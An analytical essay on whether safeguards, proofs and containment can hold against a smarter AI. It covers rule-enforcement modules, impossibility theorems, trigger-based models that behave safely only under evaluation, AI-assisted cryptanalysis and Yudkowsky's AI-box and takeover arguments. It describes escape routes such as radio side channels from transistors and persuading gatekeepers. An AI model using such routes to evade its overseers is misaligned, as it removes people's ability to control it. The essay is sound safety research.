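A machine-checked proof about a program resembles an interactive proof with only one message. Somebody supplies the proof, and a much simpler program checks every step. If the checker is correct, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, so people can use proofs written by an AI system they don't trust.

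AI systems now write many such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work like this used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test the libraries, normally by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Claude proved that these programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes.

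There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test, but the proof covers them all. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not find a fatal input. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can act only through the input, and that the processor and operating system behave like the mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. It covers only the test programs, which may not use a library the way a web browser does. It also does not rule out leaks, so a program that revealed a password and then exited normally would satisfy it.

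Some of these gaps are closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, an instruction set that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. As in the Anthropic project, the proof is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions. This matters a great deal for AI safety, where people want to prove something like "does no serious harm". *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* recommends extreme scepticism about claims that verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats from AI. The work on libraries does not refute this,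 because "does not crash" is far easier to specify than "does no serious harm".

### An adversary with "infinite intelligence"

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof about controlling an AI system directly. In its design, the AI can operate a machine only by sending commands to a rule enforcement module on a separate device. The module checks them against human-written rules and replaces any command that breaks one. In a car, for instance, it might reduce a sharp turn to the largest steering angle that is safe at the current speed. The responsible officials digitally sign the rules, and the device, which contains a security chip, refuses to load rules or software without a valid signature.

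Wang and colleagues assume that the AI is trying to cause a catastrophe and has "infinite intelligence", meaning that it knows the whole design, including the source code, and can compute the best possible attack. They prove that every command that reaches the car is still acceptable.

This adversary has at least two limits, despite its open-ended name. It can attack only through software and networks, so in Wang and colleagues' example it cannot have a robot solder its output directly to the car's controls. It also has limited computing power, because the design relies on digital signatures, which a computationally unbounded adversary could forge. Wang and colleagues write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break the cryptography only by trying every key, but this assumes there is no shortcut.

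Most of the safety comes from another assumption, that people can write rules that make every command acceptable in every situation. Given that assumption, it remains only to prove that the device enforces the rules the officials signed. Such a proof is useful, and the enforcement would defeat an AI that tried to alter the rules. But it would not stop an AI that persuaded the officials to sign a bad rule, because that AI would not need to forge anything. Wang and colleagues say that their paper does not address whether the rules are complete.

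They also built a prototype. When they tampered with the module's file, the operating system blocked it from running. In another test, the language model GPT-4o-mini planned routes across small maps. Without the module, it succeeded 90% of the time on 3 × 3 maps and 10% of the time on 7 × 7 maps. It always succeeded when the module sent back illegal moves for another try. This experiment shows that the module corrects mistakes by a model that isn't trying to defeat it.

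### Theorems about what safeguards cannot do

Other theorems limit what the defender can do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm humans, and concludes that containment is incomputable. The theorem rests on Turing's proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Zhang notes that more computing power does not help with the problem Turing studied.

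To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input. This requires unlimited memory, so it assumes unlimited capability, but it does not assume hostility. Their strict definition of containment also requires the control system to stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and to let it act the rest of the time. An overseer who blocked every program without a proof of harmlessness would never let a harmful one through, but would fail by this definition for also blocking some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that may be arbitrarily small but not zero.

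In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected that developers don't need a method that works for arbitrary programs. They compared the theorem to the fact that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, though people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could design an AI system to be easier to verify and not to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply, arguing that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics and climate change. The proofs about 123 general-purpose libraries show that verification can now handle much more than it could in 2021. But nobody has verified anything like the harmlessness of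 a large AI model, and CSER agrees that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI unlimited computing power but makes it an adviser instead of an adversary. It advises two people with limited computing power, an attacker and a defender, whose interests are directly opposed. The advice is public, and the AI cannot tell who is asking. The attacker can solve any problem that the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Under these assumptions, if the advice always enables the defender to find her best strategy, it always enables the attacker to find his.

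Mattsson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy, but described such tactics to a user who claimed to fear becoming the target. Their theorem rules out a perfect answer to such a request. It does not show that advice leaves the defender worse off, because in a game of pure conflict her best strategy guarantees her a certain result however well the attacker plays. Real victims who never see the advice have no such guarantee. The theorem also leaves developers some options, such as giving access only to vetted users. In another of the paper's models, where the AI has extra information instead of extra computing power, revealing only part of that information sometimes helps the defender and not the attacker.

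*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) assumes a worst-case model instead of one with unlimited computing power. The model behaves like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in testing and common in use. It need not be hostile. One example is a self-driving car that was tested in hardly any snow and whose owner lives somewhere snowy. If one test in 1,000 contains a trigger, an evaluator needs 2,996 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. If every input in use contains a trigger and the unsafe model fails on all of them, any method of estimating the failure rate from only 100 of these tests will be wrong by an average of more than 22 percentage points for either the safe model or the unsafe one.

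The result is weaker for an evaluator who can choose each test based on earlier answers. Srivastava still proves a minimum error, but in the same example it is less than 0.03 percentage points. Srivastava also shows that triggers can be practically absent from tests and present every time the model is used, even when the evaluator chooses the tests, but this proof requires a cryptographic hardness assumption and an evaluator with limited computing power. Whoever deploys the model holds a secret that produces triggers, and the evaluator cannot find them without it. All of these limits apply to evaluators who see only the model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator who can examine the model's internal workings may detect the trigger mechanism without ever hitting a trigger, if there is a reliable way to recognise the mechanism.

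## How stated limits have failed

A system with a correct security proof can still be broken. The proof's hardness assumption may be false, or may hold only against weaker attackers than people believed. Even if the assumption holds, an attacker may do something the threat model leaves out. In 2026, AI systems helped weaken or refute several hardness assumptions. People found the best-known attacks from outside a threat model before then.

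### Half of HAWK's key strength

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice.

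HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding a rotation that takes one lattice onto another. Earlier research had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK. One of the Claude agents investigated the idea and rejected it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that they had an attack.

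For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion operations a second, this reduces the time from about 585 years to less than five minutes. Halving an exponent has an even larger effect at the sizes people use in practice. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, 2¹²⁸ operations would take ten trillion years, while 2⁶⁴ would take about 18 seconds.

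The attack still takes exponential time, so the larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Users could restore the intended security by doubling the key size, but compact keys were part of HAWK's appeal. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), the designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. Nobody had deployed it, and the attack does not carry over to other lattice schemes.

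Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, calls the episode encouraging because the review process caught the flaw. Similarly, in 2022 two mathematicians working without AI broke another candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took about an hour. But both schemes had passed earlier rounds of review before anyone noticed their weaknesses.

Anthropic also reported an attack on a shortened version of AES, which uses seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it has no practical use even against the shortened cipher, because the defender would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At first Claude would not engage with the problem, and reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher told it that models tend to give up on AES too early and asked for new ideas,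 and a few days later it had one. Much of the evidence that AES is secure, like the evidence that factoring is hard, is that many people have looked for a shortcut and failed. Claude failed at first and succeeded after a little encouragement, so the strength of a failed attempt as evidence depends on how seriously somebody tried.

### Longer numbers, the same method

The company RSA published the RSA challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes, so that people could test how hard factoring is. From 2020, the largest one publicly factored was 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com reports that this record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source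 software to run on graphics processors and used machines that would otherwise have been idle.

The agents reduced the resources needed to run a known attack. They did not need a new algorithm, and these records did not refute the factoring assumption. The fastest published method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. By the standard estimate of its running time, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much, so the records change very little for 2,048-bit keys. Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations that own data centres full of graphics processors. Anyone still using such keys should replace them. NIST had already told US government agencies not to sign with keys that short after 2013.

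### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In late October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, is false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its specified value. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis says that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, so better algorithms could lower the exponent but not below cn.

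Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 raised to the power of

O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

As n grows, the fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks extremely slowly. Suppose the constant hidden by the O were 1, with logarithms to base 2. With 65,536 variables, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the fraction is 4/4 and the algorithm saves nothing. The fraction doesn't fall to a half until n reaches 2²⁵⁶, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

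The real constants are worse. Shortly after OpenAI, Anthropic published its own refutation, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a puzzle must be before this algorithm beats the best older methods. For puzzles with as many conditions as variables, the threshold is about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, even after improvements. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that the number of variables would have more than two billion digits. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, although a different construction might.

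The search for an AES key can be written as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle has far fewer than a billion conditions, so the new algorithms don't help a codebreaker. However, researchers had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems are hard, such as finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network, and those theoretical results have lost their support. Each result states the hypothesis as an assumption, so theorists can tell which ones to re-examine.

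*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power of n¹⁻ᵉ steps, for any fixed e above zero. If e is 0.1, for instance, the exponent is n⁰·⁹. The new algorithms are slower than that once n is large enough, so they don't refute the weaker assumption, and the usual way of deriving hardness results still works with it.

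### Two weeks of rumours

By the second half of November people expected something worse. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of speculation, including false claims on social media that somebody had broken RSA. On 28 November *The Guardian* reported rumours of important cryptographic findings at AI companies. The next day *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that 21 cryptographers had set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess new attacks and advise on disclosure. Weis, who had factored the 896-bit number, announced the group and then had to explain that the announcement was not a hint.

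*Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (Wikström, 2019) explains why vague news of this kind does damage. Suppose someone proves they have broken one of five hardness assumptions but does not reveal which. If each had a 1% chance of falling within the decade, the chance that any particular one has fallen rises to about 20%. Users of all five then have reason to worry, though four may be sound. Rumours are much weaker evidence than such a proof and should move people less. Even a small detail helps. For example, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA.

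Anthropic published the result on 30 November, in four papers on lattices. One describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. These standards are faster because their lattices have extra algebraic structure, which the new algorithm exploits. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks ignore this structure and treat such lattices as if they were as hard as ordinary ones.

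CIRG had seen the work two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, for a fixed number of structured components, as n to the power of O(log n), where n is the size of each component. In ML-KEM, n is 256 and log n is 8, so with no hidden constants the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which would be alarming. With the actual constants, CIRG found that attacking the smallest version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The older attacks need vastly fewer operations, though they are still far from feasible. The new algorithm's advantage appears only as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding components and keeping n at 256.

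Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the same papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG expects improvements to the new attack soon, but does not know whether they will make the standards any easier to break.

The advice that followed depended on which cryptography people already used. Ryan told people who use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, since a hurried change is more likely to expose their data than the attack is. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reported that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others had joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to quantum-resistant cryptography. That advice is for people who still depend on RSA and similar systems. A large quantum computer could break those systems with far fewer resources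 than the new attack needs, so delay would leave their users with the weaker option.

### Attacks from outside the model

An attacker may not need to break the assumption. The security researcher Cormac Herley, among others, has stressed that real attackers can do things a model doesn't account for, and designers of ciphers and protocols have learned this several times.

In 1998 a French team entered the Decorrelated Fast Cipher, or DFC, in NIST's competition to choose AES. The designers had a proof that it resisted differential attacks, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for a pattern in how the results differ. The proof covered a basic form of the attack, where the attacker fixes a single input difference and a single output difference. Lars Knudsen and Vincent Rijmen objected in 1999 that real differential attacks are more flexible, and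 they broke a six-round version of the eight-round cipher faster than by trying every key. That year David Wagner used a new kind of differential attack to break all of COCONUT98, a cipher based on the same theory, with only about 65,000 chosen texts.

Neither attack contradicted a theorem, but the theorem assumed limits on the attacker's method, which Katz and Lindell's arbitrary adversary principle forbids. NIST did not pick DFC as one of its five finalists.

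KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, exploited a gap in how devices handled a repeated message. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. The phone installs the key after the third message, starts a packet counter and sends the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the router repeats the third. Many phones and computers responded by installing the same key again, which reset the counter.

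The phone combines the key and the counter to produce the stream of digits that hides each packet, so restarting the counter makes it reuse digits, which is the same mistake as reusing a one-time pad. An attacker within radio range could force this by blocking the fourth message, and then work out the contents of some packets. The result was worse on certain versions of Android and Linux, because the device replaced the key with all zeros.

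Researchers had proved in 2005 that the four-message exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack leaves both properties intact. The proof did not cover when a device should install the key, or how often. Manufacturers could repair the fault without changing the cipher or the messages, using a software update that stops a device from installing the same key twice.

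Side channels are physical effects of running a program that a mathematical model leaves out, such as the power use that revealed the smart cards' keys. In 2024 Bernstein and other researchers described KyberSlash, a side-channel attack on software for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. Several programs, including the designers' reference code, divided a number that depended on the secret key. Some processors take longer over some divisions than others, so an attacker who could time the program learned a little about the key from each run. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the faster version of the attack recovered the whole key within minutes. Developers fixed the flaw by rewriting the division so that it always takes the same time.

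The lattice attack of November 2026 would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the same scheme. An adversary who wanted the key and could measure the timing would have had no reason to consider a lattice attack.

Software sometimes violates the assumption without anybody noticing. The factoring assumption applies to products of primes picked at random. A code library from the chipmaker Infineon saved time by picking primes of a special form, and in 2017 researchers found that this made the keys far easier to factor. They estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would take at most about $40,000 of rented computing. Estonia's national identity cards, as Wikström mentions, used keys from this library. Keys of the same length made from randomly chosen primes were as safe as before.

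### What the failures are evidence for

HAWK gives some support to the view that a cleverer adversary will find a way through. In less than three days, a model supervised by a non-specialist found a weakness that experts had missed in two years. The Hacker News (2026) reports further evidence from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks on which researchers tested five AI models in July. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier tier, and between six and twelve of the full-strength schemes in the harder one. Anthropic notes that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, and expects them to find weaknesses in ciphers now in use that have had too little scrutiny.

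The same record also counts against the claim that intelligence defeats any safeguard. None of the AI discoveries described here broke a full-strength cipher in wide use. Short RSA keys became easier to factor, but people had expected that for years. A model that succeeded against HAWK spent a billion tokens on AES and made no progress against the version with all its rounds. This does not prove that AES will hold, and an organisation that had broken it might keep quiet. But if ingenuity could defeat any safeguard, full-strength ciphers should have been falling too.

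The failures were also specific. HAWK's designers had claimed that recovering a key would take a particular amount of computation, so the attack showed how wrong they were and how much longer the keys would have to be. When the lattice papers appeared, CIRG could say which standards used the structure in question and which alternatives did not. It advised organisations to combine schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations and to design systems in which any one scheme can be replaced quickly. Some of this is already normal practice. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually paired with an older algorithm so that an eavesdropper has to break both.

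Combining schemes helps less if one discovery can defeat them all. Wikström warns that hardness assumptions are seldom independent unless they come from very different sources, and gives the example of factoring and discrete logarithms, the basis of several other common systems, which are not independent. Combining schemes also doesn't help against a flaw like KRACK, where the attacker never has to break the encryption. Wi-Fi users could not have learned of that flaw from the 2005 proof beforehand, although the proof made it possible to see afterwards what the researchers had left out.

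For hardness assumptions, at least, reports of failed attacks can give some warning of which schemes are weak and some evidence of which are strong. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. A report that a model failed to break a cipher is of little use unless it includes the amount of effort, as Claude's first attempts on AES showed.

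## The argument that a smarter adversary defeats any countermeasure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, are the best-known advocates of the view that no safeguard will hold against a much smarter AI. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not expect such an AI to attack a good cipher directly. Writing on Arbital, Yudkowsky compares some elaborate safeguards to a hundred-metre-high gate in the middle of a desert, which an attacker would walk round. His argument that a smarter opponent will find a way round starts from computer security and adds two claims about what people can know of a mind better than their own.

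### Security mindset

In his 2017 MIRI dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky starts from the fact that an attacker can search out a rare fault that random testing would miss. He distinguishes two ways of preparing for such an attacker. Programmers with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block them one at a time. To protect a password file, they might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because an attacker who can read the first two can probably read the others the same way. Someone with a "security mindset", a term Yudkowsky takes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, looks for an assumption to remove. The computer can instead store a hash of each password, which is enough to check what a user types. An attacker who reads the whole file still has no password to type in, so the designer no longer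 has to assume that the file stays hidden.

The cleverer side does not necessarily win. A character in the dialogue says that if a system has no way of misbehaving, it doesn't matter whether its designer has an IQ of 140 and the enemy 160, since "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". Yudkowsky wants AI developers to think the same way. He would have them build a system that measures its own improvement and suspends itself beyond a set amount until a programmer approves, rather than guess how fast it could improve overnight. He expects this to work at any speed of improvement, provided the system functions as intended.

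On Arbital, he takes the principle to its limit with the Omni Test, under which developers have built the wrong AI if it would hurt people were it omniscient and omnipotent. Developers can use the test to judge a design against an open-ended adversary without forecasting how powerful AI will become. The prediction that a real AI system will defeat every safeguard needs more support than the test provides.

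### Strategies people would not recognise

Some of the support comes from Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all the strategies open to it, usually because it is smarter than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as it did by making the same moves.

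In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that people don't, and can use them in plans that people would not expect to succeed even if they saw them. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of bringing in cold water from the river. If they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not understand how it could cool the house, because it relies on facts about pressure and temperature that nobody had yet discovered. Yudkowsky thinks an advanced AI could put people in the same position.

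The air-conditioner example is a good reason to distrust any safety case that consists of a list of blocked attacks. It is a weaker argument against a sound cipher, whose security does not depend on foreseeing the attack. An attack of that kind would have to come from outside the threat model, as KyberSlash did.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict that a superintelligent AI would win without being able to predict what it would do. They give an example in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website. They could easily predict that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, would beat them, even though they could not predict its moves.

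Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show how someone can be unsure of a player's next move but confident about the result. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. An imaginary second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The human therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that seemed unlikely probably has an advantage the human missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. The human's confidence about the result comes from knowing how each player chooses its moves.

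This is a fair answer to critics who refuse to worry until somebody names the exact attack. But it leaves open which contests the smarter side wins. Yudkowsky himself allows that in a very simple, closed domain people may already know the best play, which no opponent can improve on. People trust Stockfish to win because of its long record of wins under fixed rules from an equal starting position, and they would be less sure if it began without its queen. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

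### The premises

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers will build an AI system far better than people at finding strategies in the real world.
2. The system will want something that people would try to prevent.
3. An intelligent search can find flaws too rare to turn up by accident.
4. Every safeguard that people could put in place has a flaw this system could exploit.
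5. The system will find such a flaw and exploit it before people can stop it.
6. Therefore no safeguard that people could put in place will stop it.

The conclusion depends mainly on premises 4 and 5. Security engineers would accept the premise about intelligent search without argument, and the attack on HAWK is a recent example of it. The premise about the system's goals raises a separate question about training. One commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital article called this premise far more speculative than the assumption that a powerful optimiser will optimise well.

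Cognitive uncontainability is the main reason to believe that every safeguard has a usable flaw, and the Stockfish example is the main reason to believe that the system would find it in time. However, uncontainability implies only that people might miss a flaw if there were one, not that there is one. An eleventh-century householder could not have thought of air conditioning, but could not have thought of a working perpetual motion machine either, and such a machine is impossible.

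### "Some adversary" and "this adversary"

Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from the ease with which readers can confuse claims that use the words "every" and "some" in a different order. Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". With D for a defence and A for an adversary, three claims are at issue:

- For every defence, some possible adversary beats it (∀D ∃A).
- Some adversary that people will actually build beats every defence (∃A ∀D).
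- Some defence withstands every adversary within a stated budget (∃D ∀A, with A limited).

If adversaries have no limits, it is almost trivially true that some possible adversary can defeat any given defence. For any 20-character password, there is a one-line program that prints it, so some possible attacker gets in on the first attempt. But no single program can do this for every password. A standard keyboard allows about 3.6 × 10³⁹ passwords of that length, so a program that makes a million guesses at a randomly chosen one has less than a 1 in 10³³ chance of finding it.

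Cryptographers can agree that some possible adversary could defeat any given defence and still claim that a particular cipher is secure, because their standard of security covers only adversaries with limited resources. To show that no cipher meets that standard, a critic would have to find, for every cipher, an adversary within those limits that breaks it.

Even if every defence can be defeated by some adversary, it does not follow that one adversary can defeat every defence. In rock, paper, scissors, every throw loses to some other throw, but no throw beats all the others. A player who sees the opponent's hand before choosing, however, can always win. Similarly, a single AI system could defeat every defence if each defence had a weakness and the system could see which defence it faced, then find and carry out the right attack. Intelligence helps the system find an attack, but does not guarantee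 that one exists or that the system has the access to carry it out. The defenders must also be unable to change their defence after a failed attack, or must lose everything to the first successful one.

Yudkowsky qualifies the argument carefully in a passage on Arbital. He writes that a bridge builder needs to find one design that stays up, while a security engineer needs a design against which all possible attacks fail. He adds in brackets that he means attacks "that our opponents can cognitively access". This limits the adversary, and the disagreement about superintelligence is largely about how many attacks it could access.

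Later in the article, Yudkowsky drops the limit. He first writes that against an adversary as far above people as people are above mice, "it's possible we just can't have security". A paragraph later he describes security against superintelligences as "unobtainable". In between, he argues that such an adversary could very probably manipulate any human it can communicate with, because brains are complicated, poorly understood and have no security guarantees. This is a reason to distrust defences that put a person in conversation with the AI, but it doesn't apply to defences that don't. Yudkowsky goes on to describe one of these that he thinks has a better chance, an AI that can only answer questions about mathematical provability and can emit only 20 bits at controlled times. Twenty bits can distinguish only 1,048,576 messages, which leaves little room for persuasion.

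A plainer example comes from an online discussion that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo opened with *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Thane Ruthenis argued there that people could never enforce a deal with a superintelligence, because any tools it gave them for checking its compliance would be "guaranteed not to actually work". Even if a tool came with a mathematical proof, he argued, the proof would exploit bugs in the software that checks proofs, or in human minds. If a checker has a bug, some possible adversary could exploit it. But Ruthenis's guarantee requires that every checker people might use has a bug that a proof can trigger, and that this particular AI finds it. Proof checkers have had bugs, but their developers try to keep the critical part small, and people can run one proof through several independent checkers. Ruthenis also expected people to misunderstand what a proof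 establishes, which is more plausible because writing the right specification is hard even without an opponent.

### Limits the proponents accept

Yudkowsky does not believe that intelligence wins at everything. Even the smartest possible player can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who knows the basic strategy. Proponents also accept that people understand chemistry well enough to know that no chemist, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

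They take little comfort from such limits because every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world. The tic-tac-toe player cannot win on the board, but Yudkowsky suggests that if it runs on a computer, it might switch the transistors in a pattern that makes them act as a radio, escape onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. He raises the same worry about the AI that emits 20 bits. Researchers have found that a computer can generate signals on mobile phone frequencies by the way it accesses its memory. Engineers could block these signals with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio waves, but there may be another channel that nobody has thought of.

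KRACK and KyberSlash support his argument, since in both cases the attackers used something that the designers' model left out. His point about the wider world is also stronger than it first looks, because a limit usually applies to only one method of reaching a goal. For example, an AI that wanted gold would not need to make it from lead if it could buy some.

A limit protects people only if it blocks every route to what the adversary wants, and some limits do. If Alice encrypts a message with a one-time pad and then destroys the key and every other record of the message, nobody can recover it from the encrypted text, whether by mathematics, radio or bribery. Similarly, the tic-tac-toe player cannot act on the wider world just because that world exists. Its plan needs transistors that can transmit, a receiver within range, money and a willing bystander. Engineers can examine each of these,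 although they cannot be sure that they have thought of every other plan.

### Physics and computation

Critics often reply that a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. *The Power of Intelligence* observes that people often assume without argument that its power would be practically unbounded. Some physical limits are strict. AI Impacts, a research group, considered a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the position more finely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence can predict the path any further. But a player who wants the ball in a certain place can watch it and use the flippers. Limits on prediction constrain an adversary less if it can keep correcting its course.

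*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the think tank RAND, proposes building defences on physical and mathematical limits. In its example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks, switch to quantum-resistant algorithms and finally use a one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this approach as a hypothesis for security engineers to test. They hope to make attacks require so many resources and be so easy to detect that people have time to respond, but they do not promise perfect containment.

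Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that the physical limits on thought are far above the human level. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if matching one firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. They add that a strong advantage in just one or two respects might be decisive.

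Whether a limit on the adversary helps the defender depends on how low it is. The speed of light does not protect guards against a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than they do. But for an attacker trying every key, 10,000 times as much computing power offsets only about 13 bits of key length, so a 128-bit key would still be as hard to find as a 115-bit key is now.

Alice and Bob have an easier task than an AI developer because they want nothing from AIvan. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could confine an unaligned AI and also put it to good use. Useful work requires contact with people, and Yudkowsky once bet that he could use such contact to get out while playing an AI. He chatted privately with another person playing the gatekeeper, who would pay $20 for letting the AI out and win nothing for refusing. The gatekeeper let the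 AI out and paid. According to the essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, the AI's side often won such games, which may have helped persuade early AI safety researchers that containment was a dead end.

These games are good evidence that one person at a keyboard is a weak safeguard, since the opponent was only human. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend a sturdier safeguard in which several people must authorise an action and an attempt at persuasion risks exposure. If each of three gatekeepers gave in half the time, independently of the others, all three would give in an eighth of the time. But an argument that works on one may well work on the others, so the true figure could be much closer to a half.

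### If defenders improve too

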